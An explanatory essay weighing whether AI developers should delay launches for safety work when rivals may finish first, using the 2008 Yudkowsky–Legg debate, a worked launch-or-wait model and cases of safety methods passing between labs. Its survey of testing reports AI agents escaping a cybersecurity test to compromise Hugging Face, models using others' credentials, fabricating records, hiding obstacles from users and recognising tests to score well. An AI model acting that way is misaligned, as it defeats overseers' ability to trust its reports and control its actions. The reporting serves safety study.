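# Racing to Build AI Before Its Safety Is Assured: Is Safety Work Worth Doing When Others May Build First?

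## What is the question, and who is in the race?

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders say these systems could do great harm, but making a system safer takes time that a rival may use to get ahead. People often conclude that safety work is wasted if a less careful developer finishes first, because the world then has to live with that developer's system. The standard reply is that the work is worth doing anyway. Some people who accept this reply think careful companies should hurry, while others think nobody should be building at this speed.

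A company might have a powerful AI system nearly ready for release. Its tests have found nothing disastrous, but they are limited, and no one at the company can say with much confidence how the system will act in untested situations. A rival is about two months behind. Three more months of checking might reveal a serious flaw, but the company would probably lose its lead.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a milder version of this choice in the autumn of 2026. It delayed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had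 already slowed down in August, after disclosing in July that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, Business Standard reported in September 2026.

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of its time. Such developers are in a *race* when each gains by building its system earlier and can do so by putting less into safety. The *safety cost* is whatever a developer gives up to make its system safer: time, money, computing power or performance. Anthropic gave up mostly time and staff.

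### What assurance involves

The imagined company lacks *assurance*, meaning work that gives good grounds to believe an AI system is safe. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network on enormous amounts of data, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can tell what the trained network will do just by inspecting it.

Developers therefore test their models, but nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026), so they rely on proxies. Some are fixed sets of tasks built around known failures, such as an agent bypassing an explicit denial of permission or hiding from its user an obstacle that stopped the work. OpenAI also gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials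 to finish a job and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

Inside its network, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Monitoring, by contrast, happens while the system is working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

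Someone then has to turn the findings into what engineers call a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's Risk Reports do a similar job. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed that the risk is low but questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting.

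Extra staff can speed up safety work only so far, because rare failures may appear only after long observation and other parts of the work are research problems with no schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set out to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such tricks. Anthropic had moderate confidence of success and warned that progress might be hard to predict. It succeeded in October, ahead of its target, but the comparison alone drew on bounties that ran from April to September.

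The results also go out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because a newer model can detect that a test environment is fake when an older model could not. Meanwhile, AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of that code became a bottleneck. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. AI also helps check the code. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

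### How reliable the methods are in December 2026

Current methods catch real problems, but they cannot rule problems out. The best-known difficulty is that models can often recognize a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misbehavior fell to 0%. The model had become better at noticing the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with noticing a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, though this figure is also uncertain because the correction was only partial.

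The same doubt applies to newer, better-looking numbers. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). But test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Tests are therefore more useful for ranking two models than for estimating how often one of them will misbehave, which is what a developer needs to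 know when deciding whether to launch.

Researchers once hoped interpretability would let them understand a network completely, so they wouldn't have to guess from its behavior. That hope has faded for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and attempts to turn the maps into practical tools such as lie detectors mostly failed to beat simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's team had announced by December 2025 that it was turning away from full reverse-engineering. A year later, Jack Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

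One tool from the new approach translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers had to check their findings by other means. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are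 not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

They may have to become one fairly soon, because reading what models write is getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some researchers are more hopeful about looking inside models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding most neurons individually would still not explain what they do together.

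### Who is in front

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly tied for the lead. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62 points, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Public scores also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in internet encryption while testing such models, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* (2026). So a developer deciding how long to spend on safety may not know how close its nearest rival is.

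The main pursuers are Chinese companies, many of which release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months.

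These figures depend a good deal on the measure used. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that on October 23 Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Within weeks, Artificial Analysis had revised its method and Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, which scored 65 to Kimi's 47, according to Tom's Hardware in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) that the exact size of the gap hardly matters to American policy, because nobody has said how large a lead would be enough.

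On Raschka's measure, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up a little under half of its lead over Kimi. Anthropic has almost no lead over OpenAI and Google.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about what a developer should do in this position tend to run together four claims:

1. Safety work is worth doing even if a rival finishes first.
2. A developer should not launch a system until it has assured its safety.
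3. A careful developer should keep building, because others will build anyway.
4. All developers should slow down together.

The claim that safety work is worth doing regardless of who builds AI first holds if the work does enough good in a world where the rival wins. One way it might do so is through *transfer*, in which one developer uses safety methods, standards or findings that another produced. Amodei relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that once a company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it.

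The rule against launching early needs a standard of proof. No existing method can make safety certain, so requiring certainty would forbid any launch. If passing the available tests is enough, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the standard with a perfect score. The rule also needs a definition of "launch", since the agents that reached Hugging Face did so during a test. Companies' safety policies use different standards, and some change theirs according to what rivals do.

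The case for continuing to build rests largely on *replaceability*, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would do the same thing. People who make this claim usually have a view about who that someone is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian powers. But he also calls for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He wants careful companies to keep building while the whole industry slows down. Someone else could want the same slowdown but think that no careful company should build in the meantime. Neither position requires a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer stops while its rivals continue. Anthropic says such a pause would mainly change who the front-runner is.

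The question gets confused when people treat winning the race as a condition for doing any good. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Taken literally, the comment means that safety work isn't worth doing if a rival finishes first, which turns concern about safety into a reason to hurry. Amodei's own position is milder. He uses *race to the top*, Anthropic's term, to mean setting an example of responsible practice and using market pressure to make rivals follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also grants that this strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic must also race for the lead. The dispute is over how much influence a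 company loses by coming second. Amodei's main evidence on influence is that rivals adopt a practice after job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic, but this doesn't measure that loss.

AISI's staff can think safety work is well worth doing without believing that any careful company should be in the race to build frontier models. AISI builds none itself. It studies how to monitor them and publishes what it learns, so whichever developer finishes first can use the results. AISI does need somebody's frontier models to study, but that doesn't justify a careful company building them, because the argument for building assumes that others will make them anyway. A defender of building has to show that a careful developer can learn things, or influence its rivals, in ways that an outside body with good access could not.

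## If a rival may finish first, why not skip the safety work?

The argument for cutting safety work to beat a less careful rival is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain why the argument persuades people. Several readers argued back in the comments, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

### The 2008 exchange

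Eliezer Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). He had once planned to work at full speed on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the range of thinking people can. He kept going even after noticing that such a system might be dangerous. In late 2002 he reexamined his 1997 designs, worked out what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them, and decided he had to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to do this.

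Yudkowsky thought other researchers didn't pause for safety work because they feared the wrong thing. An AGI researcher can easily imagine reading in the newspaper that someone else got there first, and a founder knows that companies run out of money. A mistake that kills six billion people isn't real to them in the same way, so when someone suggests working on safety first, they reply that careless projects will beat them. He granted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. His main evidence was a single case, his own, since he used to say the same things. Even if he was right about their motives, their argument could still be sound.

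He also argued, without relying on anyone's psychology, that the problem is no easier when competitors are handling it badly. The best project could still build something that kills everyone. He concluded that a developer should not go ahead until it knows that doing so is safe.

Legg read this as a plan to solve safety thoroughly first and then build a powerful AGI. He thought people who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on this order probably wouldn't be first.

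Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that finishing first is worthwhile only if your plan leads to a good outcome, and a better one than your rivals would produce. A group that drops safety to save time gives up its reason to win. Yudkowsky also wrote that safety can't be added to a finished AI, because doing the right thing has to be what the whole system does. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that a developer either gets over or doesn't. He thought a developer should in theory be able to pay attention to both the wall and its rivals, but wouldn't manage it in practice.

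Legg wasn't satisfied. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future if it wasn't going to be first. He also didn't think it would be so hard to improve on the alternative, since most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He would rather someone launched a machine that would only probably kill us than one that almost certainly would. Under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he summed up his position as maximizing the safety of the first powerful AGI, because that is probably the one that matters.

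Nesov partly accepted this argument. He wrote that if doom is otherwise 99.9% certain and you know a plan has a 1% chance of working, you should use it. But he denied that a team doing its best at the last minute would have even that 1% chance. He compared it to guessing a 150-bit secret key after working out the first 100 bits. Working out ten more makes a correct guess about a thousand times likelier, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion.

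Legg eventually asked for a concrete example in which you wouldn't want to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Nesov replied that he had been treating the project as pass or fail, since safety is a very small target. He had no objection to taking someone's AGI design, halting its deployment and developing a safe system from it. By this point the two mostly disagreed about the factual question of how much partial precautions improve the odds.

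A developer might argue that it should skip certain precautions because a rival is even more reckless, and that the better chance of beating the rival outweighs the worse expected result if its own project succeeds. Carl Shulman, who later wrote about AI arms races (Shulman and Armstrong, 2011), commented that this reasoning "is not wrong", but that it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

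### When is it better to wait?

Shulman's trade-off is easy to write down if we assume that the first powerful system anyone launches settles how things turn out. A developer can launch now or wait until it has finished its safety work. Four numbers matter:

- s₀ is the chance of a good outcome if the developer launches now.
- s₁ is the chance of a good outcome if it finishes the safety work and then launches first.
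- r is the chance of a good outcome if the rival launches first.
- q is the chance that the rival wins while the developer waits.

Launching now gives a good outcome with probability s₀. Waiting gives s₁ if the rival is too slow and r if it isn't. So waiting is better when

(1 − q)s₁ + qr > s₀.

If s₁ is larger than r, which it should be if the safety work is any good, this rearranges to

q < (s₁ − s₀) / (s₁ − r).

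The right-hand side is the break-even value of q. The numerator is the gain from the safety work if nobody interrupts it, and the denominator is the world's loss if the rival's system launches instead of the developer's finished one.

Nobody knows the real numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. If s₀ is 0.4, s₁ is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the break-even q is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of being overtaken should still wait. At 80% it should launch, because launching gives 0.40 and waiting gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Launching a very dangerous system can therefore be the better choice, as Legg said.

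But there is no such case when s₀ is no higher than r. Waiting gives some mixture of s₁ and r, and because s₁ is higher than r, that mixture can't be worse than r. Rushing to be first therefore never helps, even if the rival is certain to win. Nesov's first reply makes the same argument without symbols.

The calculation also shows how little separates Legg from Yudkowsky. They can agree completely about the race and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about s₀, the chance that a hurried but well-meaning group succeeds. If r is 0.01, s₁ is 0.95 and a careful group has a 95% chance of losing the race, waiting is worth about 0.06. Someone who thinks s₀ is 20% should launch. Someone who thinks it is 1%, no better than anyone else's chance, should wait, even though waiting will almost certainly mean losing the race.

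### How much safety work is enough?

Few developers face a single choice between launching today and finishing all their safety work. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Yvain framed the question more realistically. Yvain argued that a developer that has thought about safety at all is already more likely to build a safe AI than one that hasn't, so it should keep researching until the last moment when it is confident it will still win. The question is then how much research is needed before going full speed ahead has a better expected result than continuing.

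The same arithmetic gives a rule for each month. Call the current chance of a good outcome s, the chance that the rival launches in the coming month h, and the amount that a month of work would add to s, g. Another month is worth it if

g > h(s − r) / (1 − h).

With s at 0.6, r at 0.2 and a 10% monthly chance of being overtaken, a month of safety work has to raise s by at least 4.4 percentage points to justify the delay. This threshold rises as the developer's system gets safer, because there is more to lose if the rival wins. Safety work probably also gets less productive once the easy problems are solved, so at some point the developer should stop and launch.

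The monthly rule works if safety improves fairly steadily, but it can fail badly if progress looks like Yudkowsky's wall. Suppose s stays at 0.3 for eleven months, then jumps to 0.95 in the twelfth, when researchers solve the central problem. If r is 0.2 and the monthly chance of losing is 2%, the rule would have the developer launch right away, because another month of work wouldn't raise s. But waiting the whole year would raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.30 to about 0.79. The developer therefore has to decide whether to expect steady progress or a late jump before it can use the rule.

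People who now have a lot of influence over the answer were arguing about it in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of Yudkowsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser talking with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt suggested that the more technical safety research was done, the later developers could add safety. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would find themselves with a superintelligence that had a 90% chance of working. He argued that anyone who understood the system well enough to get that far could reach 99.99999% with slightly more effort. He also didn't believe that statistical testing could get anyone to 90%.

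The evidence from current models looks more like Steinhardt's scale. Developers measure how often models misbehave, change the training, and see the rates change. But Yudkowsky worried about what happens when the conditions change. He argued that even if a system behaves well 10,000 times in simulation, its first action in the real world isn't just one more trial of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize its alignment tests, which is a small example of this problem. Steady progress on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a much more capable system would be safer too.

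The standard of proof also affects the race. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a precise definition of what made the AI safe and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the initial system had that property, though he didn't claim this would give certainty. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) proposed that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical, and as aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person, but acknowledged that developers should aim higher. If a looser standard takes less time to meet, adopting it lowers q, but it may lower s₁ too. A developer could lose the race by waiting for a proof, or delay its launch for little added safety if its standard is too loose.

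### Mistakes that make launching look better

In the worked example, the developer thought its system had a 40% chance of turning out well (s₀) and that it had an 80% chance of losing the race (q), so it decided to launch. Waiting was worth 0.34, so launching was a mistake if the true s₀ was below 0.34. If it was 0.25, for example, the break-even q rises from 0.71 to 0.93, and launching would have been the better choice only if the developer's chance of losing was above 93%.

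Other mistakes have the same effect. The table starts from the developer's estimates and changes one number at a time to a value that might be correct.

| What is actually true | s₀ | s₁ | r | q | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is right about everything | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Its own system is less safe | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
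| The rival is more careful | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The rival is slower | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| The safety work achieves less | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Small errors in these numbers can together change which choice is better, and no one can currently estimate any of them to within five percentage points. If the true values are s₀ = 0.35, r = 0.25 and q = 0.75, each of the developer's estimates was off by only five points, but waiting is better (0.41 versus 0.35).

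If the errors were random, they would partly cancel out. But a developer is likely to overrate its own system, underrate its rival's, and worry that the rival is closer to finishing than it is. All three errors favor launching. Optimism about safety work favors waiting. At q = 0.6, a developer that expects s₁ to be 0.9 will wait, but if the work can only raise s₁ to 0.6, it should have launched. I don't expect this error to balance the others, because a developer looking for a reason to hurry has little motive to overestimate what more safety work would achieve.

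Suppose two rivals each think a good outcome is 40% likely if they finish first and 20% likely if the other does. At least one of them is wrong, and if the true chance is 30% for both, neither makes a good outcome more likely by finishing first. The danger grows with more developers, because it takes only one overconfident developer to launch. If five developers each have an independent one-in-five chance of overrating their system enough to launch it, the chance that at least one will is about two in three.

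Fear of a rival has misled governments before. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argue that mistaken fears about other countries' technologies led the United States to rush to build weapons it didn't necessarily need. The atomic bomb is a more complicated case. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), physicists worried until the Trinity test in July 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The United States had pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one. Germany's surrender two months before the test removed any chance of a German bomb, but the project continued.

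Yudkowsky had his own reason to think q was lower than it looked. He told Yvain that anyone clever enough to build AGI would probably realize how dangerous it was before finishing, and that those who didn't would waste much of their time on vague and imprecise methods. A later commenter, William_Quixote, objected that intelligent people can have different values. Oil executives, for example, are very capable and seem willing to impose large risks on other people. The commenter added that institutions can push a decent person into acting on the institution's values. This objection has held up better than Yudkowsky's argument, since frontier developers in 2026 are making rapid progress without anything like the proof he wanted.

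We can also be too pessimistic about a careless rival. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei suggested that there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and its working at all. If so, even a company that cares only about its product would have to solve part of the safety problem, and r would be higher than it seems. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe.

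### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation sorts every future into good or bad. Another commenter, timtyler, objected to the pass-or-fail view on the grounds that there is probably a range of outcomes, some more desirable than others. This can change the decision. Keep the original chances of a good outcome, but suppose that some of the remaining futures are disappointing rather than catastrophic:

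| Who launches first | Good | Disappointing | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, now | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The developer, after the safety work | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| The rival | 20% | 60% | 20% |

With q at 0.8, launching now still gives the better chance of a good outcome, but it has a 20% chance of catastrophe, compared with 16% for waiting. If a disappointing future is half as valuable as a good one, the options are almost equal, at 0.60 for launching and 0.59 for waiting. So two people who agree on every probability can still choose differently if they disagree about how much worse a catastrophe is than a disappointment.

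The single number r also combines two reasons to distrust the rival, that it may lose control of its AI and that it may misuse an AI it does control. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is partly about the second. Suppose each side's system would have a 50% chance of staying under human control if launched now. If it did, the developer would use it well 80% of the time and the rival 40% of the time. That gives s₀ = 0.4 and r = 0.2. If safety work would raise the developer's chance of control to 90%, s₁ is 0.72. At q = 0.8, the developer should launch, because launching gives a 0.40 chance of a good outcome and waiting gives about 0.30. Now lower the current chance of control to 10% for both sides, with safety work still raising the developer's to 90%. The developer is still twice as likely as the rival to use a controlled AI well, but launching now gives a 0.08 chance of a good outcome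 and waiting about 0.18. Who builds an AI matters much less when neither side is likely to control it. Political reasons for racing are therefore most convincing to people who already think the technical problem is mostly solved.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, and none of their product launches so far has ended the race. A company that delays a model by two months loses some customers and perhaps some influence, but it can still release the model. A calculation that assumes the first launch settles everything applies to a system powerful enough that its developer, or the system itself, could prevent others from catching up. Developers may not know in advance which system that will be.

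The value of q isn't fixed either, and a developer that treats the rival's schedule as fixed can help create a race. If the rival sees the developer hurrying, it may hurry too and cut its own precautions, which raises q and lowers r.

Finally, a developer may have to build a system to learn how to make it safe. This was Legg's first objection in 2008, and Karnofsky made a similar one in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky agreed that researchers would have to solve the philosophical problems Yudkowsky cared about, but argued that they would have much better tools once AI had advanced. He thought the right laboratory was one where "you're able to poke your AI", not one of pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that by then it would be too late to change the design. He thought developers could reuse individual parts of an AI built without much thought for safety, but probably couldn't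 add a safe architecture on top of the whole system.

Karnofsky and Legg look more right about this than Yudkowsky does. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him they were the most popular approach. Every leading AI system is now a neural network. Much of today's safety research, such as translating a model's activations into words, requires a trained model. Still, theorists anticipated some of the problems, including that a system may behave differently after testing than during it.

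If safety researchers need advanced models, a developer that refuses to build any may never reach the s₁ of 0.9 in the example. But this is a reason to build a system and study it, which a developer can do without launching it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that building carries some risk even without a launch. Published safety work may also help other developers and so raise r, which the calculation has so far held fixed.

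## How can safety work help if another developer gets there first?

Safety work can still help after its developer loses the race, as long as the winner uses it. A developer that works out how to catch its own model sabotaging a task can publish the method, and the company that launches first can use it on a different model. This transfer is the main answer to the worry that a losing developer's safety work is wasted. Legg's 2008 objection that a team's work was unlikely to matter unless the team finished first holds only if little of that work would reach the winner.

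In the worked example, a developer with an 80% chance of losing the race did better to launch now (0.40) than to wait (0.34), with r, the rival's chance of a good outcome, set at 0.2. Suppose the rival can use what the developer learns while it waits, and this raises r to 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the developer should wait. A rise of 7.5 percentage points in r would make the two options equal.

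Such a small change matters because the rival wins in 80% of cases. Raising the rival's chance of a good outcome by one point raises the value of waiting by 0.8 points, while the same improvement in the developer's own finished system raises it by only 0.2. If a developer is certain to lose, all the value of its safety work comes from what transfers to the rival.

Transfer also weakens the case for rushing, because losing is less bad. With r at 0.3, the break-even chance of losing rises from 71% to 83%. If transfer raised r to 0.4, the rival's system would be as good a bet as the developer's unfinished one, and launching early would gain nothing. A smaller rise may not be enough to justify waiting. With r at 0.3 and a 95% chance of losing, waiting is worth only 0.33, compared with 0.4 for launching, so the developer should still launch. A developer too far behind to launch first doesn't have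 that choice, but it benefits from any rise in r.

### Published methods and tools

Google drew on Anthropic's work for part of the safety training of its first Gemini models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes a process for creating safety training data that was "loosely inspired" by this method. Google replaced Anthropic's principles with variants of its own content policies, such as staying neutral about elections. So a rival can adopt another developer's method for controlling a model without adopting that developer's views about what the model should do.

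A more recent case of a safety technique passing from Anthropic to Google is better documented. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), separate models meant to stop jailbreaks by screening what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that also surveys how developers screen their traffic, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

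Anthropic then greatly reduced the computing power needed for screening by using activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a model has already produced, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined probes with a small external classifier. The combination could be harder to jailbreak than the small classifier alone on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while using a hundredth of the computing power. Anthropic estimates that a system of this kind adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

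By January 2026, Google DeepMind was using probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's results as evidence that probes were promising, and tests one of Anthropic's designs against the team's own. The team wanted to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long document dilutes the signal from one harmful passage, so one of the new designs uses the highest-scoring pieces of text instead. The team also tried passing only uncertain cases to a full language model. This produced fewer errors than using the language model for everything and cost about a fiftieth as much.

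Google might have done this without Anthropic. Researchers had been using simple probes since 2016, and the idea of passing hard cases to a classifier that uses more compute is even older. Anthropic's work probably saved Google some of the time and risk of finding out whether probes could catch misuse of a frontier model. The benefit is also limited, since Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense. Still, a competitor took up the method, fixed one of its weaknesses and published the fix as a case study for other developers.

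Developers can also share ready-to-run tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents test another model for bad behavior. Anthropic had already used such agents in a joint exercise with OpenAI to look for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designer intended). AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specializes in AI evaluation. Rivals may accept the tool more readily now that they don't have to rely on a competitor to maintain it.

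### Staff and outside evaluators

When people change jobs, they bring knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which approaches a team tried and dropped. Amodei did safety research at Google and then worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic with several former OpenAI colleagues. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems, moved to Anthropic in 2024.

These moves can also reduce transfer. Safety researchers tend to leave a company they think is careless for one they think is careful, but the careless company may finish first. If it loses the people who knew how to make its system safer, r goes down. A researcher who cared only about raising r would be more willing to work for the likely winner, provided its managers would listen.

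Outside evaluators can carry lessons between companies without changing jobs. An assessor who has seen how one company's monitoring fails will know what to look for at the next. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting, and in November 2026 it agreed, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to place assessors inside OpenAI.

Confidentiality limits how much embedded evaluators can pass on. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

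### The race to the top

Amodei thinks rivals will copy a safety practice if it helps Anthropic hire people. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody has to organize it.

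He stresses that this is different from hurrying to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes theirs. In the worked example, the race to the top is a way to raise r, whereas rushing is a way to lower q, the chance that the rival wins. But Amodei admits that the two are hard to separate. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

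Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, are a recent test of the theory. Anthropic pledged to give them access like an employee's, and on September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

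OpenAI probably had motives besides competition with Anthropic. Altman made the promise after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. Later that month, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House document agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. When the program began, OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House commitments and, Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

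The weaker copy also points to a problem with relying on recruits. A candidate with two job offers can easily find out that both companies have embedded evaluators, but not how much those evaluators can see. A rival can therefore win the candidate back by copying the visible part of a practice and skipping the more demanding part.

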